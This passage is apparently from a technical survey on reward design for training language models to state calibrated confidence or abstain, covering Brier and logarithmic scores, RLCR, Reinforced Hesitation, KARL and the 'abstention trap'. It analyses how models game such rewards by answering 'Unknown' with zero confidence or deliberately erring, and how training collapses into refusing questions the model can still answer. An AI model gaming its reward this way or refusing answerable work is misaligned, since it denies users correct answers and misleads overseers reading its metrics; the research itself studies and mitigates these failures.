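The proof depends on the weight of the correctness reward. On its own, the Brier score is just as good for a model that is certainly wrong and says so as for one that is certainly right and says so. With a correctness weight of α, the reward is αC − (q − C)², and an honest reporter expects

αp − p(1 − p) = (α − 1)p + p²

| p | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
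| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A model can always reach the top row by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. This scores higher on average than an honest attempt when p is below 1 − α. At α = 0, it beats every honest attempt that could fail, and at α = 0.5, it beats honest attempts on questions where p is below 0.5. The problem disappears at α = 1, the weight in RLCR.

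A low weight α can also make the model choose the worse of two serious answers. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected rewards at α = 0 are −0.24 and −0.21, so the less likely answer scores better. At α = 1, they are 0.36 and 0.09, so the more likely answer does.

At α = 0.5, the expected reward falls until p reaches 0.25 and then rises. On a question with p = 0.4, a slightly worse answer would therefore lower the expected reward, and only an answer almost certain to be wrong would raise it. Training can still arrive at such an answer, because if one response in a group is "Unknown" with zero confidence, it scores 0, while the honest attempts average −0.04.

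When every response is either right or wrong, a fixed error penalty λ has the same effect as adding λ to α, so the requirement relaxes to α + λ ≥ 1.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, adds ln q to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is also highest at q = p, but no finite weight on correctness is enough to prevent deliberate errors.

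If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly and says so, a wrong answer adds ln 0.99, or −0.01, to its reward. A correct answer adds ln 0.01, or −4.61, plus the weight α. With α = 1, the model therefore loses 3.61 for being right and almost nothing for being wrong. A larger α only moves the problem to harder questions, because ln q has no lower limit. Answering wrongly on purpose scores better on average than an honest attempt when the chance of a correct answer, p, is below about 0.65 at α = 1, below 0.31 at α = 2 and below 0.018 at α = 5.

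Setting a minimum stated confidence, ε, fixes this. It is then enough for a correct answer stated at ε to earn at least as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence, which requires α ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε). If ε is 1%, α must be at least 4.6. Similarly, Damani and colleagues' proof extends to other proper scoring rules only if they are bounded.

### General conditions

Tan, Lin and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, characterise all the smooth rewards that cannot be gamed in this way. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Their conditions amount to the following:

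- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At every q, q·f′(q) + (1 − q)·g′(q) = 0.
- At the lowest confidence, f is at least as large as g.

The second condition makes honesty optimal because, when the true chance is q, the expected gain from raising the report slightly above q cancels the expected loss. SEVA's term fails this condition because 0.15q − 0.10(1 − q) is zero only at q = 0.4.

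The third condition removes the incentive for deliberate errors. Given the second, an honest reporter's expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it is at least zero at the lowest confidence, it is at least zero everywhere. The Brier reward with α = 0.5 fails because, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns −0.5 and a wrong one earns 0. With α = 1, both earn 0 and the reward passes. A reward for correctness alone also passes, but only in a weak sense, because the model can state any confidence without affecting its reward.

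Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting these conditions is a weighted combination of the earlier three-valued rewards for answering or abstaining, each with its own answer threshold t and an error penalty of t/(1 − t). Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering under every threshold below q and abstaining under every one above it.

Suppose a model has probability p = 0.6 of being correct, and the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 for a wrong answer. Its expected reward for answering is 0.47 at the first threshold, 0.20 at the second and −0.60 at the third. It should answer at the first two and abstain at the third, which it does by stating any confidence between 0.5 and 0.75. Adding thresholds narrows that range until only 0.6 remains. Using every threshold t from 0 to 1 with a weight of 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward exactly. A linear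 reward like SEVA's has only one threshold, so the model's stated confidence can show only whether p is above or below it.

In the general form, a correct answer at zero confidence can also receive a fixed amount more reward than a wrong one. Tan and colleagues credit this margin to Xuan and colleagues' 2026 work on tool-using agents. In the Brier reward, the margin is α − 1.

### Where gaming appeared in training

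Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training it for 500 steps with each reward. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer and its confidence in one response. They did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because earlier work had found that doing so biases confidence.

One of the test sets, HotpotQA-Modified, varies difficulty by changing how many relevant sources the model sees. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten sources, two of them relevant, and the researchers removed two of the ten. Easy questions keep both relevant sources, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither, so the model has to rely on its existing knowledge. The table shows accuracy after training, with each reward rescaled so that the confidence score has a weight of 1.

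| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath-103K | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.4% | 67.4% |
| Brier, α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| Brier, α = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 67.1% |
| Brier, α = 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, α = 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 43.3% | 66.6% |
| Logarithmic, α = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 63.4% |

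On every set, the model stopped giving correct answers when correctness was not rewarded. At α = 0.5, the Brier reward cut accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, relative to training for correctness alone. By the end of a run in which the model gamed the reward, it could respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward with α = 5.3 did not reduce accuracy in this way. The lowest possible confidence in this experiment was 1/202, and at that limit a weight of 5.3 is just enough to prevent this.

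How much models gamed the reward depended heavily on the questions. With the Brier reward at α = 0.5, accuracy fell to zero on DeepMath-103K but barely changed on BigMath and the original HotpotQA. Models trained only for correctness reached about two thirds accuracy on the unaffected datasets and about 42% on the affected ones. These results fit the threshold of 0.5 for whole datasets, but not for the hardest third of BigMath, where correctness training reached 32% and the α = 0.5 run kept nearly all of that accuracy. The model may need to recognise that it will probably get a question wrong before it can learn to give up on it, and a missing source is easier to notice than a difficult piece of algebra.

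Standard measures of confidence can make a model that games its reward look better, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers can predict its errors very well. Calibration error sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. On HotpotQA-Modified, the logarithmic reward with α = 1 gave a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the Brier reward with α = 1. But the model trained with the logarithmic reward answered only 9.5% of questions correctly, compared with 41.7% for the model trained with the Brier reward.

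Some developers may want a model to give up when it is likely to be wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold t, then subtracting f(t) from the reward for correct answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. With the RLCR reward, however, this sets the threshold too high. If the model has probability p of being correct, an honest attempt earns (p − t)² on average and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns t², so giving up earns more until p reaches 2t. A separate reward for abstaining offers more direct control.

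### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs missing. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence. They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone, and with a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The last column gives the average calibration error on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

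| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's figures are consistent with stating nearly 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error equals its error rate, and its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR almost removed the calibration error, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also slightly outperformed the second model, the use of which doubles the number of large models to train and run.

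The AUROC of 0.69 limits a controller more than the calibration error does. A correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time, so a confidence threshold would still let through many errors and block many correct answers. Calibration also transferred only partly to the other datasets, where RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 was less than half that of the correctness-only model but seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA.

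In mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried a short phase of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on non-mathematical tasks dropped significantly, perhaps because the model lost some of its earlier abilities.

Tan and colleagues' results with the same reward suggest that the loss in accuracy varies. On HotpotQA-Modified, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than with correctness-only training, and its calibration error fell from 0.55 to 0.06. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy fell 2.1 points, from 43.7% to 41.7%, and its calibration error fell less, from 0.38 to 0.15. Its accuracy fell 2.5 points on the hard questions and 0.2 on the easy ones.

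### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

The Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other rewards that meet the general conditions do not. Tan and colleagues order the rewards from overconfident to underconfident. Correctness alone is at the overconfident end, followed by a family called Overconfidence-k, in which larger values of k are closer to that end. RLCR's Brier reward is in the middle, followed by Underconfidence-k and then the Brier-log Hybrid, which gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

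The table shows the expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.7 when its true chance of being correct is 0.8. The last two columns show how far the trained 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Loss at q = 0.9 | Loss at q = 0.7 | Excess confidence, BigMath | Excess confidence, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
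| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 18.3 | 33.1 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| Brier, α = 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.016 | −4.2 | 10.9 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.5 | 10.8 |

Excess confidence generally falls from top to bottom, as Tan and colleagues predicted. But the losses differ far more in size than in how they balance overconfidence against underconfidence. Under Overconfidence-1000, an error of 0.1 in either direction incurs almost no penalty. The model was overconfident by 70 points on BigMath before reinforcement learning, so much of the remaining overconfidence may be there because the penalty was too weak to remove it within 500 steps. On HotpotQA, the model remained about 11 points overconfident even with the Brier-log Hybrid, which in this example penalises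 overconfidence twice as much as underconfidence.

### Losing accuracy without gaming

A reward can satisfy all three conditions and still give the model little incentive to improve. The conditions require only that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. For the RLCR reward, the gap is 2q, where q is the stated confidence, so at a confidence of 0.1 a correct answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. If training lowers the model's confidence on hard questions before it has learned to solve them, most of the incentive to solve them disappears.

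The starting model was weakest on DeepMath-103K, and the results on that set fit this explanation. Under every reward in the table, a correct answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The second column follows from the reward formulas.

| Reward | Gap between right and wrong at q = 0.1 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 42.4% | 0.57 |
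| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 42.0% | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic, α = 5.3 | 0.59 | 43.3% | 0.06 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 42.9% | 0.02 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.25 | 41.4% | 0.03 |
| Brier, α = 1 | 0.20 | 40.6% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.17 | 41.6% | 0.03 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 39.2% | 0.04 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 0.11 | 26.4% | 0.03 |

Accuracy stays near 42% while the gap is large and declines as the gap shrinks. The Brier-log Hybrid, which cannot be gamed in theory, lost 16 points of accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of the ungameable rewards as largely similar to those of correctness-only training, which is true on this dataset except for the hybrid. On the other datasets, the hybrid stayed within about two points of correctness-only training, so instability in a single run could also explain the loss.

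If the small gap is the cause, raising α above 1 should help, because it adds α − 1 to the gap at every confidence level without changing the best report, q = p. Calibration would probably get worse, since the confidence score would make up a smaller share of the reward. The logarithmic reward with α = 5.3 shows both effects, although it also differs from RLCR in its scoring rule. Training with it gave higher accuracy than the Brier reward with α = 1 on DeepMath-103K and about the same accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, where its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the Brier reward.

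## Penalties for errors and the drift to constant abstention

When a model answers every question and states a confidence, someone else still has to decide which answers to use. The three-valued reward (1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know") trains the model to make that decision itself, by answering only when its confidence is above the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). In several experiments, this reward greatly reduced errors, but in others the model ended up declining every question, including those it could answer.

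Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and benchmarks reward guessing. They propose penalising errors, giving some credit for abstaining, and stating the penalty openly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the recent interest in such rewards to this paper.

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain when they should. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time on grade-school mathematics, and none abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions. They abstained somewhat more on harder questions. On the science questions in GPQA, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no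 stated penalty and 21% of the time at a penalty of 100. At that penalty, it should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right.

### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, with a separate run for each value of the error penalty, λ. With λ = 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, 2 and 5, errors fell to about 2–3%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

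They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The table shows results on 2,538 validation problems, with 16 responses to each.

| λ | Answer threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
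| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the error penalty λ from 0 to 1 reduced errors by 5.2 points and correct answers by only 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 points but correct answers by 19 points. This second increase is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is more than about 7.6 times as valuable as a correct answer. The figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose which version of each model to report using the same problems they used to measure the results.

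Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 puzzle model again when it abstained, up to 64 times in total. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so errors rose from about 3% to 7%. They also built a cascade that starts with the λ = 10 model and moves to models trained with lower penalties until one answers. On MATH, the cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 answers. But the last model in the cascade answers almost everything, so the error rate was 10.0%, not much better than the 11.4% of the λ = 0 model alone.

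The puzzle runs became unstable at high penalties. With λ = 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, according to the main text, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle, though an appendix describes this run only as answering fewer puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery at λ = 10 as a sign that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost its ability to solve puzzles.

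The token limit probably encouraged abstention too. The training code cut off responses at 4,096 tokens. Before training, 90% of attempts at hard puzzles and 25% of attempts at easy ones reached that limit. An unfinished response lost λ/2, or 10 points at λ = 20. The model could avoid this loss by abstaining early, even on a puzzle it would have solved with more tokens.

### The abstention trap

TruthRL, a 2025 method by Wei, Yang and colleagues, uses the three-valued reward with λ = 1 and GRPO. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same kind of reward to compare with their own method. They used 19,200 factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, and a larger language model judged the answers. The last column shows the average score at λ = 1, which is the share correct minus the share wrong.

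| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-valued | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −0.26 |
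| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-valued | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.02 |

The three-valued reward produced the fewest errors on both models, but it also halved Qwen's correct answers. Training with this reward on factual questions also made Llama abstain more on other kinds of task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Llama's abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

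With a batch size of 64, the Llama model quickly reached 100% abstention. Every response in every group then earned 0, which left the model nothing to learn from. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely.

Gao and colleagues call the drift to constant abstention the "abstention trap" and attribute it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, most groups with both answers and abstentions had no correct answers. If seven responses in a group of eight are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. These values don't depend on λ, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

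The push toward abstention is right for a question that the model always gets wrong, but it does harm when it also makes the model abstain on questions that it usually gets right.

### Why refusing everything looks like progress

Che and colleagues explain how this can happen, starting with the decision to answer or abstain. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the corresponding log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), which training adjusts. The expected reward is a[p − λ(1 − p)], and it changes with v at a rate of

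a(1 − a)[p − λ(1 − p)]

The factor a(1 − a) is small when the model is almost certain to answer or almost certain to abstain, because a change in the log-odds then barely changes the probability.

Many training methods also include an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. Engineers often expect the anchor to stop the model from drifting too far. But if the anchor has weight κ and the original log-odds are v₀, its contribution to the rate of change is

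−κ · a(1 − a)(v − v₀)

This contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so as the model approaches constant abstention, the reward's push and the anchor's pull back towards the original model both shrink to zero.

Suppose λ = 4.5, so the answer threshold is 0.82. One question in five has p = 0.95, and answering it earns 0.725 on average. The other four have p = 0.25, and answering each loses 3.125 on average. Answering everything therefore loses an average of 2.36 per question. Suppose also that the model cannot yet tell the two kinds apart, that it starts by answering 90% of questions, and that κ = 0.01.

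| Share answered | Average reward | Push towards abstaining | Anchor's pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2.12 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.18 | 0.59 | 0.0055 |
| 10% | −0.24 | 0.21 | 0.0040 |
| 1% | −0.024 | 0.023 | 0.00067 |
| 0.01% | −0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.000011 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table. A perfect policy would answer only the questions with p = 0.95 and earn an average of 0.145. Going from answering 90% of questions to answering none raises the reward by 2.12, 94% of the improvement a perfect policy would achieve. An engineer who watched only the reward would see it climb quickly and level off just below zero, as it might in a successful run. Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

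The anchor cannot rule out constant abstention, because the KL divergence stays finite even when the model never answers. In the example, the divergence would then be 2.30, which would reduce the training objective by only 0.023 at κ = 0.01. Reversing the direction of the divergence would make the penalty for never answering infinite, but with the same weight, the model would still answer only about 0.4% of questions.

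### What has to be true for the collapse

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, training collapses to constant abstention only if answering everything loses reward on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the questions share parameters. If each question had its own log-odds of answering, training would raise them for questions with p = 0.95 and lower them for those with p = 0.25, and the model would end near the best policy.

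In the main model, the log-odds of answering are a constant, shared by all questions, plus a multiple of a confidence signal between 0 and 1. The constant falls because most questions are not worth answering, and this makes the model abstain even on those that are. To recover, the model has to put more weight on the confidence signal. In the example, the average reward becomes positive only when the model answers questions worth answering more than 17 times as often as the others.

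The model learns this distinction only from questions it answers, and it answers fewer and fewer. The weight on the confidence signal grows with the logarithm of training time, so the time needed to escape constant abstention grows exponentially with the weight required. The model can eventually leave this long plateau, but perhaps not within the planned training run.

The vanishing anchor helps explain why the model does not return to answering, but it doesn't start the drift to abstention. In the table, when the model answers 50% of questions, the anchor's pull is only about 1% of the push from the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle runs had no anchor at all, and one of them still ended in constant abstention.

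Those runs fit the condition on average reward. A model that answers every puzzle and gets 84% right, as the λ = 0 model did, would earn an average reward of 0.04 at λ = 5, −0.76 at λ = 10 and −2.36 at λ = 20. Abstention on easy puzzles came close to 100% only at λ = 10 and λ = 20, where this average is negative. The comparison is rough because accuracy was lower at the start of training and unfinished responses also lost reward.

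### How group normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO adds another problem when the model rarely answers. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group abstain and one answers. The lone answer's advantage is 2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, because λ cancels here too.

The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/2. Training behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose. At λ = 4.5, p = 0.7 is below the proper threshold of 0.82, and answering loses 0.65 on average. But a lone answer has an average advantage of +1.06, so training encourages the model to answer.

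The size of the penalty stops mattering only when the probability of answering is well below 1/G, where G is the group size, because groups then rarely contain more than one answer. At higher rates, the size matters again and training discourages the model from answering the same question. For questions with p between 0.5 and 0.82, these opposing effects balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, if each question has its own parameters. Group size then influences the answer rate on these questions more than the error penalty does.

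Erasing the penalty does not prevent the collapse in the earlier example, because the average push is still towards abstaining. But it may make the collapse easier to escape. By the same arithmetic, the push would reverse if the model answered good questions 2.2 times as often as bad ones, instead of 17 times.

If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions, and those groups provide no training signal. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample more until they have enough groups with differing rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this makes each update larger but leaves the expected effect per sampled response unchanged, so it can't prevent the collapse.

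They tested whether the penalty is erased by calculating every possible group outcome and by training a four-parameter decision rule on a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B. At low answer rates, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 gave the same push. When the group size rose from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the behaviour changed shifted by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Their full-model training runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so they provide no evidence about this effect.

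### The collapse in full language models

For the full-model experiments, Che and colleagues used short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. On 80% of the training questions, the model's initial accuracy was between 15% and 35%, and on the other 20% it was at least 90%. The answer threshold was 0.82. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering.

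The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times with different random seeds and tested it on 500 other questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

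A control experiment shows that the push toward abstention came from the reward on low-accuracy questions. The researchers removed that reward signal and kept everything else the same, including the anchor on those questions. The median probability of answering the 500 test questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. In the original runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero at the end of training, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control was 108.

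A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed but later recovered. This model was already more cautious and initially answered about half of the questions it could get right. By step 10, its median probability of answering had collapsed, and it stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The model left this plateau between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median returned to 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer.

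These results show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is. Both models come from the same family, and Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose reward. Their main proofs also don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters for answers and refusals.

The design of the choice could matter too. The model had to decide in its first token, before writing any reasoning. In Reinforced Hesitation, the model reasons first and can then abstain, so it has more information when deciding whether to answer. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text.

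Answering everything can easily lose reward outside such constructed mixtures. At λ = 4.5, it loses reward whenever average accuracy is below 82%. At λ = 1, the threshold drops to 50%, but accuracy on hard factual questions could still plausibly fall below it. The benchmark AA-Omniscience uses the same reward at λ = 1, and when it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero.

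### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues argue that their theory is compatible with TruthRL and *TIAR* (2026), a method that reweights advantages to teach abstention. Both reduced false answers without drifting toward constant refusal. Both use λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Their training questions may also have been easy enough that a model could earn a positive reward by answering all of them, particularly if it could consult retrieved documents. Che and colleagues call this plausible, but they did not measure accuracy on those questions.

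The experiments by Gao and colleagues offer a partial check, because both of their models started with negative scores at λ = 1. With correctness-only training, Llama reached 56% accuracy, so answering everything would eventually have earned a positive reward. Qwen reached only 37%, which would have kept the reward negative. This fits the final abstention rates under the three-valued reward, which were 54% for Llama and 83% for Qwen. Neither model ended up abstaining on everything, so a negative starting score does not always lead to constant abstention.

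Che and colleagues add that a rising reward in a run of normal length does not show that training has avoided the plateau. To check, a developer could track coverage on a fixed set of questions the model is known to answer correctly, and occasionally force it to answer them. If coverage falls while forced accuracy holds, the model is refusing questions it can still solve.

### Making the reward for abstaining depend on the question

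KARL tries to avoid constant abstention by rewarding abstention only when the model seems unable to answer. If at least one response in the group is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and an error or abstention loses 1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error loses 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the ordinary half, a group with only errors and abstentions has no effect on the model. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward, which is meant to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

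The first stage matters because the new reward has its own problem, which is that the more often the model abstains, the stronger its incentive to abstain becomes. Suppose a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns 1 with probability p. Before normalisation, answering is therefore better when p is above about 0.20. But if each of the other responses has only a one in ten chance of attempting an answer, a correct answer is less likely to appear among them, and the threshold rises to about 0.63.

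Tests of the method's separate parts on Llama are consistent with this. When Gao and colleagues used the new reward from the start, the model got 36.0% of questions right and abstained on 50.0%, compared with 42.7% and 40.6% for the full method. When the first stage used only the ordinary reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and could not relearn to abstain in the second stage, because it never produced an abstention for training to reward.

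Whether KARL is an improvement depends on λ, the penalty for an error. Compared with the three-valued reward, KARL raised Llama's correct answers by 7.8 points and its errors by 5.2 points, which is better only if λ is below 1.5. For Qwen, correct answers rose by 14.4 points and errors by 19.1, so λ would have to be below about 0.75. Gao and colleagues report that KARL has the best reliability score on every factual dataset, but their measure favours answering because it gives 0 both to a model that always abstains and to one that is always wrong. KARL also has no constant for the error penalty, so a developer cannot directly make it more cautious for medical questions than for trivia.

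### Training on every question and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence q, and the system later withholds answers whose confidence is below the answer threshold. Apart from a constant, the training reward is RLCR's with the correctness weight α raised from 1 to 2, so that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one even at zero confidence.

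The incentive to report q = p does not contain the factor a(1 − a), so it does not fade as the model becomes more cautious. The model also keeps attempting hard questions and can learn from the results, which a model that always abstains cannot do.

In simulations at λ = 4.5 with a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions and received an average reward of 0.199. The model trained to report confidence answered 44.2% and received 0.194. The model trained to abstain answered no questions, even after 10,000 units of training time.

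This repair requires the continuous signal. When Che and colleagues gave the same reward to every confidence level below the threshold, the model again had a region where it could not learn. In one simulation, its confidence settled at 0.7499, just below the threshold of 0.750.

They then trained the language models on the same mixture of questions as before. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, while the average Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

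In these experiments, Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small probe on the model's internal state. They did not test confidence that the model states in words, which may reflect how committed it is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. The probe was also a weak point, since at the start it cleared only 47% of a set of questions that the smaller model got right more than 90% of the time.

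Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on MATH support training the model to abstain. The experiments compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence under a Brier-based reward like RLCR. The second model's answers were withheld when its confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, especially the largest. These conditions were much less likely to cause a collapse into constant abstention than those in Che and colleagues' tests, since answering every MATH problem would have lost reward only at λ = 10.

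## Confidence and compute in one reward

A model can report its confidence honestly and still use far too much computation, because a confidence score alone doesn't penalize computation. A developer can combine a confidence score and a compute penalty in one reward, but the two interact. Depending on how they are combined, the model may use computation as if there were no penalty, or it may stop working on hard questions that it could have solved.

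### Multiplying confidence by compute

A developer who mainly wants to prevent long, confident errors might deduct an amount proportional to both confidence and compute:

R = C − μqKW

With μ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.36 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and no penalty at a stated confidence of zero. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 at any stated confidence. The model therefore does best by always stating zero, which avoids the penalty. It can then keep thinking as long as further tokens raise its chance of success at all. The developer loses control over length, and the stated confidence carries no information.

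With an added bonus of a·q for correct answers, the model does best by stating a confidence of 1 when p is above μK/(a + μK) and 0 when p is below it. The linear rewards above also favor stating 0 or 1, but here the threshold rises with length. With a = 0.4, it is 0.2 after 2,000 tokens and 0.5 after 8,000, so an answer with p = 0.4 would get full confidence at the first length and none at the second.

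Subtracting the Brier score as well makes a false report of zero costly, but the product still distorts the report. The expected reward then changes with q at a rate of 2(p − q) − μK(1 − p), so the best report is

q = p − μK(1 − p)/2

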